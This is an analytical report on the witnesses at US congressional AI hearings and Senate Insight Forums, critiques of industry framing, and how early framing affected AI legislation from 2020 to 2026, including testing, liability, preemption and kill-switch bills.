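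Several witnesses fit two columns. Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio count as academics, although Marcus had founded companies and Bengio had industry ties. Eric Schmidt counts as civil society because he ran a policy non-profit in 2023, long after leading Google. Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini worked at universities but spoke for groups that campaigned on AI ethics. All four insiders who testified in September 2024 are in the former-staff column, though Helen Toner had been a director of OpenAI, not an employee, and Margaret Mitchell was working for another AI company, Hugging Face. Moving Schmidt, Marcus, Bengio and Mitchell to the company columns would raise companies' share of the seats from 37 to 42 per cent.

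Companies and their trade associations accounted for 12 of the 32 witnesses before 2020 and 15 of the 41 from 2023 on, almost the same share. Academics' share fell from 31 to 20 per cent, and all four government witnesses appeared before 2020. Evaluators and former staff first appeared in 2024. The only witnesses invited because an AI product had harmed their families were three parents, who all testified at one hearing. None of the 73 witnesses represented a union.

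OpenAI supplied seven of the 14 developer witnesses, five of them before it released ChatGPT. Neither Google nor Meta sent anyone to these 18 hearings, though both had much larger businesses and Google testified elsewhere. As a small laboratory that wanted to talk about the long-term future, OpenAI was evidently more willing to testify, and perhaps more welcome, than companies that members already wanted to question about privacy and elections.

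### All AI hearings since 2017

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, covers AI-related hearings in general. It reports that the number of witnesses rose from five in 2017 to 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, fell in 2024, and then rose to 102 in 2025.

| Congress | Academia | Industry | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | 26% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
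| 2025 (first year of the 2025–2026 Congress) | 15% | 37% | 10% | 38% |

Industry is the largest group in 2025 according to the chapter's text, but in its chart "other", which includes civil society and non-profit organisations, is one point higher. The fall in government and academic witnesses matches the pattern in the 18 hearings, but the near-tripling of industry's share does not.

The two counts probably differ because of how they treat the early years. Four of the 18 hearings took place in 2017 and 2018, and seven of their witnesses came from companies, trade associations or OpenAI. For seven to be 13 per cent of the total, Congress would have had to hear more than 50 AI witnesses in those two years, which is hard to reconcile with a count of five in 2017 and only gradual growth until 2019. Stanford HAI may have counted trade associations and the then non-profit OpenAI as "other", leaving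 IBM, Intel and NVIDIA as the industry witnesses, or it may have missed some hearings. Industry's share has probably grown across all AI hearings, since companies have become more eager to be heard, but by less than the rise in Stanford HAI's figures. If trade associations are still under "other", the 37 per cent for 2025 is also too low.

### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

Leach studied who the witnesses were and what they said at all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Richard Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The three hearings not in the table above covered legislation, journalism and election deepfakes. Across the six, 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony.

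She first listed each witness's affiliation. She then marked passages in the hearings that expressed an idea about AI, each one to six lines long and mostly about three, and grouped them into themes. As she worked, she wrote memos on the shared understandings that were emerging. This method, called thematic analysis, produces an interpretation of the material rather than the frequencies that most counts of frames get from content analysis.

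Two theorists guided what Leach looked for. Steven Lukes argued that the most effective power works by shaping what people think their interests are. Langdon Winner argued that society has the most choice about a technology when it is new, which is why Leach chose early hearings. Winner's example was a mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California. It helped large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, yet people who objected to it were dismissed as enemies of progress. In the hearings, Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up.

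Witnesses from both industry and academia said that AI would bring enormous benefits. William Dally of NVIDIA spoke of advances that would "revolutionize" health care, education, climate and more. Sam Altman hoped that future tools would help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but said that current systems could not. Two months later, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and stopping climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, estimated that AI as capable as people would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach argues that such promises make any present harm seem acceptable.

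Some speakers presented AI as inevitable. Dally told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone could copy the algorithms. Altman described a choice between releasing systems gradually and building a very powerful one in secret, then releasing it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice because it leaves out the option of not building the system. Blumenthal said a pause would not happen and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement.

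**American AI carries American values.** Leach calls this framing "AI nationalism", a phrase she takes from an essay by Ian Hogarth and widens to cover national ideals as well as rivalry between states. Rijul Gupta, whose company DeepMedia works on deepfakes, contrasted China's state-driven rules and Europe's rights-driven ones with a market-driven American approach. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wanted AI that strengthened "open markets, open societies, and democracy". Leach argues that once people think of AI companies as carrying the country's values, criticism of the companies can sound unpatriotic.

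### How far the evidence supports Leach

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and that industry supplied ten of sixteen. Her own appendix lists 21 people.

| How Leach's appendix classifies them | People |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| Academia | 3 |
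| News and broadcasting | 3 |
| State government | 1 |
| Academia, formerly civil society | 1 |

Industry's share is therefore 38 per cent counting only current, full-time representatives, and 62 per cent counting everyone with a present or past connection. David Evan Harris, whom the appendix lists as formerly in civil society, had also worked at Facebook, and adding him raises the wider share to two-thirds. But the wider count includes Marcus, Toner and William Saunders, who criticised the companies. Counting Saunders as a voice for the industry is misleading, since he told senators that he could have stolen OpenAI's best models. Technology companies were the largest single group at these hearings, but "overwhelmingly" overstates their share.

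The quotations show that senators and industry witnesses held the same beliefs, but they are weaker evidence that senators got those beliefs from industry. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used the genie metaphor in May 2023, four months before Dally did. When Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer, he also said that senators "haven't really talked about" the benefits much, which suggests that the benefits had not dominated the hearing. Russell called his $14 quadrillion figure "a huge magnet" pulling the world forward, then warned about losing control of the result, so he was also explaining why people would find it hard to stop.

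Leach goes further, writing that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power. But Altman had asked for licences that an agency could withdraw, and Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed a licensing law. Licensing would have limited the companies and might well have slowed them. Leach is right, though, that neither Altman nor Blumenthal wanted a pause.

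Her sample is narrow, since one subcommittee under one Democratic chair held all six hearings, and she quotes only Democratic senators. She leaves out Hawley, although he attacked the companies' power at length and wanted people to be able to sue them, which fits none of the three beliefs. She coded the transcripts alone, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have marked the same passages. The paper also shows signs of haste, such as assigning a quotation from Dally to a hearing at which he did not appear.

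Leach's openly critical standpoint does not make her findings wrong. But she looked for beliefs that rested on industry's framing or on older ideas of progress, so she was unlikely to find a shared belief that worked against the companies. One such belief may be that Congress failed on social media and must not fail again, a view common to both parties.

She also relies on the linguist Emily Bender's argument that language models only copy patterns and that general-purpose systems will never do what their makers promise. That argument looks much weaker since a model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If some of the benefits are real, senators who expected them were not simply repeating a sales pitch. Leach's question about who would receive the benefits and who would bear the costs is still a good one.

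### The nine closed forums of 2023

While Blumenthal held public hearings, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group invited many more people to nine private "AI Insight Forums". The group's members were Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader; Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat; and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Its official lists have 174 entries. Five people are on two lists, including Schmidt and Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir.

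| Forum | Companies and trade groups | Civil society | Universities and research institutes | Unions | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening forum, 13 September | 19 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Innovation, 24 October | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Workforce, 1 November | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| High-impact uses, 1 November | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Elections and democracy, 8 November | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Privacy and liability, 8 November | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
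| Transparency and copyright, 29 November | 11 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| AI risks, 6 December | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| National security, 6 December | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All nine | 77 | 52 | 23 | 16 | 6 |

These counts use each person's first affiliation on the official list. Law firms and consultancies are counted as companies, and think tanks as civil society. "Others" are mostly current or former officials. Companies and trade groups had 44 per cent of the places. Miller, who tracked the forums for Tech Policy Press, counted 44 industry participants out of 108 in the first six, a similar share.

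The forums were more varied than their reputation suggests. Unions had 16 places and outnumbered companies at the workforce forum. The reputation comes from the opening forum, which included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. According to Miller, the last forum, on national security, was also lopsided, with only two civil liberties groups and one union to counter the technology and defence companies.

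The sponsors said they worked outside the committees mainly because AI did not fit within any one committee's responsibilities and because they wanted an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts who seldom met could challenge one another while senators moderated. In public, chief executives have to consider shareholders and lawyers, and senators have to consider their audience. The sponsors presented the forums as an addition to hearings and invited every senator.

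Some evidence suggests that people did speak more freely. Participants told Miller that the looser format was one reason the head of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, got so much time at the forum on high-impact uses. They also said that a labour leader answered him by pointing to the surveillance of workers and protesters. But sixteen people shared two hours at that forum, or seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Dominique Harrison, a specialist in racial equity, said she had no time to answer the financial companies' account of AI in banking.

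The forums also educated fewer senators than the sponsors hoped. More than 65 attended the opening session, where they could not ask questions. Besides the hosts, two senators attended at least part of the December session on catastrophic risk, and five attended at least part of the one on national security.

The best-known objection to the format came from another Democrat, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. Warren, who attended the opening session, said that closed sessions for technology giants set a "terrible precedent" and asked why even the press had been shut out. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) contains the fullest objection. Merve Hickok, who testified to the House in March 2023, and Marc Rotenberg, a privacy lawyer who has testified to Congress dozens of times, work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy. They wrote after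 Democrats had won the Senate in the 2026 midterms, when the party was debating who should be Senate leader.

In June 2023, they and the youth group Encode Justice had asked Schumer to publish the briefing materials, open future meetings and include people harmed by badly designed systems. They point out that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings even though its subject was national security. They argue that neither reporters nor the public could check what executives told senators in a closed forum.

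This last argument is the strongest, because outsiders should be able to check a company's claims about its own safety testing. Participants' written statements are public for most of the forums, but no record of the discussions is. Their request about people harmed by AI also had little effect. Unions and civil rights groups spoke for such people, but the official lists do not identify anyone as one of them.

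Hickok and Rotenberg also say that secrecy contributed to the failure of AI bills, because the public did not understand the proposals or why they were needed. That is doubtful, since the forums did not replace public hearings. Blumenthal held one on AI legislation the day before Schumer's opening session, and more witnesses testified about AI in 2023 than in any other year up to 2025. Schumer's explanation, that Republicans walked away from negotiations, is at least as plausible, though he had an interest in blaming them.

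### Why the mix varies

The majority party chooses most of the witnesses, so one person often presents the minority party's view, such as Hickok in March 2023 or Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute in May 2025. R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* describes Kak as "a witness for Democrats".

Party explains only part of the difference between panels. At the 18 hearings, Republican chairs gave 41 per cent of the seats to companies and trade associations, and Democratic chairs 27 per cent. Without Ted Cruz's panel of four executives in May 2025, the Republican figure drops to 36 per cent. Hawley, also a Republican, heard from no companies at his chatbot hearing four months later. Blumenthal, chairing the same subcommittee both times, gave companies two of three seats in May 2023, when he wanted advice on writing rules, but invited none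 of their current representatives in September 2024, when he wanted evidence of misconduct.

Who testifies on a subject also depends on which committee takes it up. According to Ban and colleagues, officials dominate House panels on the armed forces and foreign affairs, while businesses have a larger presence at committees such as Energy and Commerce, Agriculture and Banking. Up to 2025, the House heard 36 witnesses on AI in finance and economic policy and the Senate heard three, according to Stanford HAI.

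People invited to testify can decline. Witnesses are usually eager to testify, and Ban and colleagues note that a committee can subpoena those who are not, but committee chairs often leave the witness's seat empty instead, which draws attention to the absence. Altman and Zuckerberg both stayed away from hearings to which Hawley had invited them, but both had attended Schumer's opening forum, where senators could not question them. Executives seem to choose where they appear as well as when.

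Some persuasion happens before anyone testifies. Sarah West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, attributed the friendly tone of Altman's first hearing partly to events such as his private dinner with lawmakers. AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI* also reports her complaint that executives such as Schmidt encourage the idea that AI is too hard for Congress to understand. This is a critic's interpretation, and Altman's support for regulation would have pleased many senators anyway. But if she is right, the companies had more influence than the witness list shows.

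### Whether different witnesses change what is said

Ban and colleagues compared the language of different types of witness, though not for AI specifically. In House hearing transcripts from ten Congresses, ending in 2016, they counted words that tend to go with analytical statements, meaning claims about a policy that evidence could show to be false. After allowing for the committee, the issue and features of the hearing, they found that officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and ordinary citizens and religious groups the lowest.

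The gap was small, with an official using roughly 32 more analytical words than a citizen in typical testimony of about 1,900 words. Word counts also don't measure what citizens contribute. The parents at Hawley's hearing would probably score low, but they had read their children's conversations with the chatbots, which no other witness on that panel could describe first-hand.

The type of witness may matter more for which argument gets made. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who looked at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020 and found that executives of information companies presented privacy every time as a matter of user choice and control. Under that definition, a company can keep collecting data as long as users have clicked to agree. Without those executives, a senator could still have made the argument, but it would not have come up so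 reliably.

Russell described a similar pattern at the closed forum on catastrophic risk, where Schumer asked each of the 17 participants for a "p(doom)", the probability that very advanced AI would end in catastrophe. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. He was one of the most worried people in the room, and there is no transcript to check his account against. The financial interest may not have shaped their beliefs, since people who think the risk is negligible are also more likely to invest in AI. Either way, inviting more investors would have lowered the average answer, and with it the estimate of a senator relying on the panel.

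A single witness can also keep a subject under discussion. Software that manages workers came up only briefly at the Senate jobs hearing of October 2023, which had no union witness, but the union leader Carlos Aramayo described it in detail two years later. At Schumer's national security forum, many companies wanted the government to make "big bets" on AI, and the request for strict oversight of the spending came from Matthew Biggs, the only union president present.

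Witnesses have less control over members' questions. In July 2023, for example, most of the senators' questions were not about the catastrophic risks that the witnesses had come to discuss. The witnesses' effect is also hard to separate from that of the chair, who usually picks the subject, the title and most of the panel. Cruz had titled his hearing "Winning the AI Race" before any of the executives mentioned China.

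## Whether early framing limited later laws

The way members of Congress first described AI may have limited the laws they could pass later. On this account, early talk of innovation and rivalry with other countries made research funding easy to pass and binding rules hard, even after members began to worry about bias, children and catastrophe. A binding rule here means a duty on a company that a regulator or court can enforce. Leach similarly argues that talk of inevitability left no room for refusing the technology, but that argument covers only the hearings of 2023 and 2024.

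Early framing could limit later laws by putting the burden of proof on members who propose rules for AI companies. They have to show that a rule will not slow the country down, while members who propose research grants do not have to show that the grants will do no harm.

The claim that early framing limited later laws would gain support if wording from the early hearings appeared in statutes, if opponents of binding bills cited innovation or China, and if Congress regulated other technologies more easily. It would lose support if research money also proved hard to get, if Congress passed binding AI rules, or if it failed to pass binding rules just as often on subjects that nobody called a race. The order of events is weak evidence, because Congress can pass grants more easily than legal duties on almost any subject. "Early" has to mean 2016 to 2018, because ethics had overtaken innovation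 in members' tweets by the end of 2019.

| Hearings or forums | Text that followed | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and ethics hearings, 2016 to 2019 | National AI Initiative Act, March 2020 | Fund and coordinate research; voluntary standards | Law since January 2021 |
| Altman's hearing, May 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, September 2023 | License the most capable models | Never became a bill |
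| The same hearing | Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Compulsory federal testing | No vote by mid-September 2026 |
| Nine Insight Forums, autumn 2023 | Senate roadmap, May 2024 | $32 billion a year for research; further study of rules | Congress did not provide the money |
| Chatbot hearing, September 2025 | Two bills, September and October 2025 | A right to sue; a ban on companion chatbots for minors | Apparently not law |

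### The research law of 2020

The House Science Committee wrote the bipartisan bill that Jim Baird had promised in June 2019. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's Democratic chair, introduced the bill in March 2020 with its senior Republican, Frank Lucas, and Congress added it to the annual defence policy act. President Trump vetoed the defence act for reasons unrelated to AI, including that it did not repeal Section 230, the liability shield for websites. Congress overrode the veto, and the National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021.

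The act's first stated purpose is to ensure "continued United States leadership" in AI research, which is close to what Cruz and Will Hurd had called for. The act created a White House office to coordinate federal research, supported a network of research institutes and authorised a little over $6 billion over five years.

Congress accepted some requests from the June 2019 testimony and left others out of the act. Jack Clark of OpenAI wanted NIST to test systems, and the act told NIST to develop standards and a framework for managing AI risks. Georgia Tourassi recommended research on legal and social effects, which the act supports. Meredith Whittaker asked for compulsory assessments of algorithms, disclosure to consumers and protection for employees who reported problems. The act contains none of these and makes NIST's framework voluntary.

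Johnson had complained that the Trump administration treated ethics as "an add-on", yet her own act treated it mainly as a research topic. The leadership frame may explain this, but so may her committee's jurisdiction. The Science Committee writes research laws, and would probably have written one even if every witness had talked about discrimination.

Members of the same Congress proposed both research and rules on deepfakes, which allows a closer comparison. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill in June 2019 that would have required people who made deepfakes to label them. It never left committee. Another bill, which directed NIST and the National Science Foundation to support research on fabricated media, became law in December 2020. This fits the claim that early framing limited later laws, though research bills with little funding had few opponents, whatever the subject.

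Research money was also harder to get than the claim implies. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. In May 2024, senators still described the $32 billion a year that the National Security Commission on AI had requested as a goal. In March 2026, Mark Muro mentioned a much smaller target that the government had also missed.

The competition frame led to more legislation on chips. In 2022 Congress passed what Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, calls a $280 billion semiconductor and research bill, and about $50 billion of it was actual funding for the chip industry. The frame has also supported rules that bind companies. The defence act of August 2018 included a law on export controls, which the Biden administration used in October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Describing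 AI as a contest therefore favoured restrictions on what companies sold to a rival over restrictions on how they treated people at home.

### From licences to compulsory tests

On 8 September 2023, less than four months after Sam Altman asked senators to create a licensing agency, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for a law. It proposed an independent body to license sophisticated general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. It also covered lawsuits by people harmed by AI, export limits, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

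The framework's licensing requirement came largely from Altman's testimony, and its provision for lawsuits came from Hawley's arguments at the hearing. The senators went further than Altman by including high-risk uses in the licensing requirement. They did not turn the framework into a bill, but they did introduce a single-issue bill under which Section 230 would not protect generative AI. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass that bill without a recorded vote, and Cruz objected.

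Their later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, was more modest in form.

| | Altman, May 2023 | Framework, September 2023 | Bill, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the developer | Get a licence and pass safety tests | Get a licence and accept audits | Take part in federal testing before deployment |
| Government body | A new agency | A new independent body | The Energy Department |
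| Models covered | Those above a threshold of capability | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |

The bill drops the new agency and the word "licence", but it would still bar developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part in testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day. They would not have to pass the tests, so the requirement is binding but weaker than a licence. The bill's threshold for an advanced model is the one Jason Matheny of RAND gave the House Science Committee in June 2023.

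Moving the tests to the Energy Department also made the proposal easier for Republicans to support, since they did not have to create a regulator. The department already runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so loss of control could look like a familiar security problem. In December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues from both parties had tried a similar approach with the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill for federal review of the largest models. Its sponsors evidently thought the competition frame could help pass a binding rule.

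In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. In a letter that Solender quotes, they said that recent hacking by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. They did not get a vote before the election recess.

This history gives limited support to the claim that early framing limited later laws. Despite the early frames, senators of both parties proposed binding rules within months of seeing ChatGPT, but the proposals became less demanding as the leadership frame returned in 2025. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development, saying "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Hawley and Blumenthal bill had not proposed a moratorium.

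### The roadmap of May 2024

The best evidence that early framing limited later laws is the roadmap that Chuck Schumer's Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published on 15 May 2024, after the closed Insight Forums. Its first policy section, on supporting innovation, takes up nearly five of its 31 pages.

The four senators wanted at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible", emergency funding to make up the shortfall, and the remaining money for the research accounts in the 2022 chips law. They also named bills to pass, including one to give researchers shared access to computing power and data, and another for prize contests of the kind Greg Brockman and Andrew Moore had recommended in 2016.

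They were much less specific about duties. They encouraged committees to look for gaps in existing law on high-impact uses such as lending and housing and, "if necessary", to place case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses. They also encouraged consultation with unions and legislation on training, and backed a bill to collect better statistics on automation. They acknowledged that "some have concerns" about bias and asked committees to explore how AI might affect groups differently. None of the bills they named in these sections would have required a private developer to test a model before release.

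The forums had included unions and many critics of the industry, but the senators turned the requests for money into funding targets and most of the requests for rules into topics for study, as the claim predicts. But they also chose to include only what they saw as areas of consensus. Two Republicans and two Democrats could agree on research money without agreeing on companies' obligations to the public, so the unanimity they sought may explain the imbalance even if the hearings of 2016 to 2018 had no effect.

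Congress's next actions fit the claim badly. It ended the session without providing the $32 billion or passing the shared computing bill or the prize-contest bill. Yet it did pass one of the binding measures that the senators had only supported considering, which included legislation on intimate images shared without consent and on harmful deepfakes. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. It makes publishing such images a crime, including those made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's complaint.

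The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2. The act, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, is a serious counterexample to the claim that binding rules are hard to pass, especially as its Republican sponsor, Ted Cruz, had described AI as a contest more consistently than any other senator. Danielle Citron had described the harm to the House Intelligence Committee in June 2019, almost six years before Congress acted. The act places duties on people who publish the images and on websites that host them, but none on developers of image generators. It therefore does not contradict a narrower claim about rules for the companies that build AI.

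### The chatbot bills

Hawley's hearing with the bereaved parents led to bills faster than any of the others. Thirteen days later, on 29 September 2025, Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective ones. On 28 October Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. It would require companies to check users' ages, ban companion chatbots for minors, and make chatbots regularly disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals.

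The GUARD Act addresses Megan Garcia's complaint about chatbots posing as therapists, and it adopts Mitch Prinstein's request for regular disclosure and Robbie Torney's request for age checks. Its ban goes further than the limits Torney wanted. The AI LEAD Act is weaker evidence of the hearing's influence, because Durbin was already preparing a liability bill when the parents testified.

Neither bill seems to have become law by the autumn of 2026. Neither depended on the innovation or competition frame, so if early framing had limited later laws, one would expect them to have made better progress. The Kids Online Safety Act, an earlier children's bill about social media that needed no theory about AI, also stalled. It passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Strong agreement about harm to children can produce a bill in two weeks, but the bill can still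 wait years to pass, regardless of what people said about AI in 2016.

State legislatures acted faster than Congress. In October 2025 California enacted safety rules for companion chatbots, including reminders to minors that they are talking to a machine. Its legislators had heard the same arguments about innovation as Congress, and most of the companies were based in their state. They could pass the law because one party controlled the legislature and because Congress had declined to stop them three months earlier.

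### The 99 to 1 vote

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had worried about AI and jobs in 2023, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it.

In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, because the special procedure for budget bills excludes provisions that have no effect on the budget. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked Altman about Garth Brooks's songs in 2023, and her state had since passed a law protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. She negotiated a shorter, five-year version with Cruz, decided that it still did too little for children and artists, and offered an amendment to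 remove the moratorium.

The Senate adopted her amendment on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim. The Senate had a Republican majority, and two months earlier Cruz had held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" whose witnesses wanted uniform national rules. If the competition frame limited what senators could do, its effect should have been greatest here. Instead, Blackburn's argument about protecting children and musicians prevailed, with help from governors who did not want to lose their powers.

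The margin of the Senate vote overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, its remaining supporters had no reason to vote for a measure that was going to lose. The vote also created no duties for AI companies. It left the states' powers as they were, so senators did not have to agree on what the rules should be. The claim that early framing limited later laws is about federal rules, and senators who voted with Blackburn could still oppose all of those. The vote does refute the stronger claim that the language of rivalry was powerful enough to remove existing rules.

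### The bills of 2026

A year later, many of the same members were negotiating a deal to override some state laws in return for federal requirements on the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, who had defended the ten-year moratorium, and Lori Trahan, who had argued against it, circulated a draft in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

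Obernolte and Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set duties that vary with the size of the developer, including risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The bill shows how far the Republican position in the House had moved from the moratorium, a ten-year pause that required nothing of companies. It would override state laws on AI development for three years and require the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk.

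| Proposal | Main sponsors | Main content | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Republican; Trahan, Democrat | Audits and incident reports; three-year override of state laws on AI development | House committee chair endorsed part of it in October |
| Senate draft | John Thune, Republican; Klobuchar, Democrat | Reported duty of care, power to block unsafe models, override of state laws | Talks at a standstill in late September |
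| Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Republican; Blumenthal, Democrat | Compulsory federal testing | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Liability bill | Hawley; Chris Murphy, Democrat | Liability for reckless design | Announced on 29 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, independent; Greg Casar, Democrat | A ban on building superintelligence | Not expected to pass in 2026 |

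Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Klobuchar wrote the Senate draft. It built on their bill from the previous Congress, which passed the Commerce Committee and would have required developers of the most critical systems to certify their own compliance with federal standards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the new draft would let the government stop a model from being released. That power would come close to the licensing that Altman had proposed and then called disastrous.

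Despite Thune's support, Cruz and Klobuchar said on 29 September that the talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

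Members of both parties also produced bills for a "kill switch", a way for people to shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted to require one in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. John Kennedy, who had joked in 2023 about a "berserk wing" of the AI community, planned a Senate version (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported the idea.

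Democrats had alternatives that left state laws alone. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for what she called "catastrophic" risks, and Trahan released a draft making it easier to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported both proposals without naming either lawmaker. Cantwell wanted constant oversight by the government and independent experts. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, noted that her framework did not discuss preemption, the overriding of state laws. Adam Thierer replied that there could be no compromise without preemption.

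Hashim and Irwin predicted that none of these bills would pass in 2026, but thought the proposed ban on superintelligence was gaining support. Senator John Hickenlooper's change of tone suggests that they were right about the growing support. When he chaired a hearing on jobs in October 2023, he expected to show that there was "nothing to be afraid of". In a letter of 19 November 2026, he told the candidates for Senate leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and that he wanted them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

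The early framing did not fix what members could propose. The 2026 bills, unlike those of 2020, included a ban, compulsory audits and powers to shut models down. Any lasting effect of the early framing must be on which bills get a vote.

### How AI became partisan in the states

State legislatures are a useful comparison because they have passed binding rules on AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied why legislators of both parties agreed about AI at first and why that agreement weakened. Daniel Schiff, one of the three, also counted the AI messages of members of Congress.

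A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Respondents chose between two statements. The first was that AI's benefits for innovation were tremendous and its social and ethical risks would not be too difficult to address. The second was that the risks were a major concern and innovators needed to take them more seriously. Seventy-three per cent chose the second, as did 70 per cent of Republicans. Sixty-five per cent wanted to start regulating immediately, with no significant difference between the parties.

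The parties differed over the means, with 67 per cent of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted less formal oversight or self-regulation. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among those worth listening to.

Fewer than 2 per cent of those invited took part, and legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The sample also included only about 43 Democrats. With groups of this size, a gap between the parties of less than about 17 percentage points will usually not be statistically significant, so the survey may have missed moderate differences. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is large enough to take seriously.

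The authors then followed four laws through committee hearings and votes.

| State and year | Subject | What divided or united the parties | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Software that scores defendants before trial | Sponsors dropped a test for bias and kept public access to records | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | AI in hiring | Notice and consent were easy; reporting applicants' race was not | Bipartisan, then some Republicans opposed |
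| Colorado, 2021 | Insurance pricing | Civil rights groups against insurers, with no academic witnesses | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Face recognition by police and schools | Six academics in favour; the technology's users divided | Bipartisan |

The Idaho case shows how framing can change a bill. Its Republican sponsor first said the software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that the problem was speculative and that the existing bail system was more unfair. The sponsor then began talking about "black box" software instead and removed the requirement to show that a tool was free of bias. The bail industry had helped write the bill, because software that let more defendants go home without paying bail threatened its business. An industry that stands to lose from a technology can persuade conservative legislators to regulate it, much as musicians did in Tennessee.

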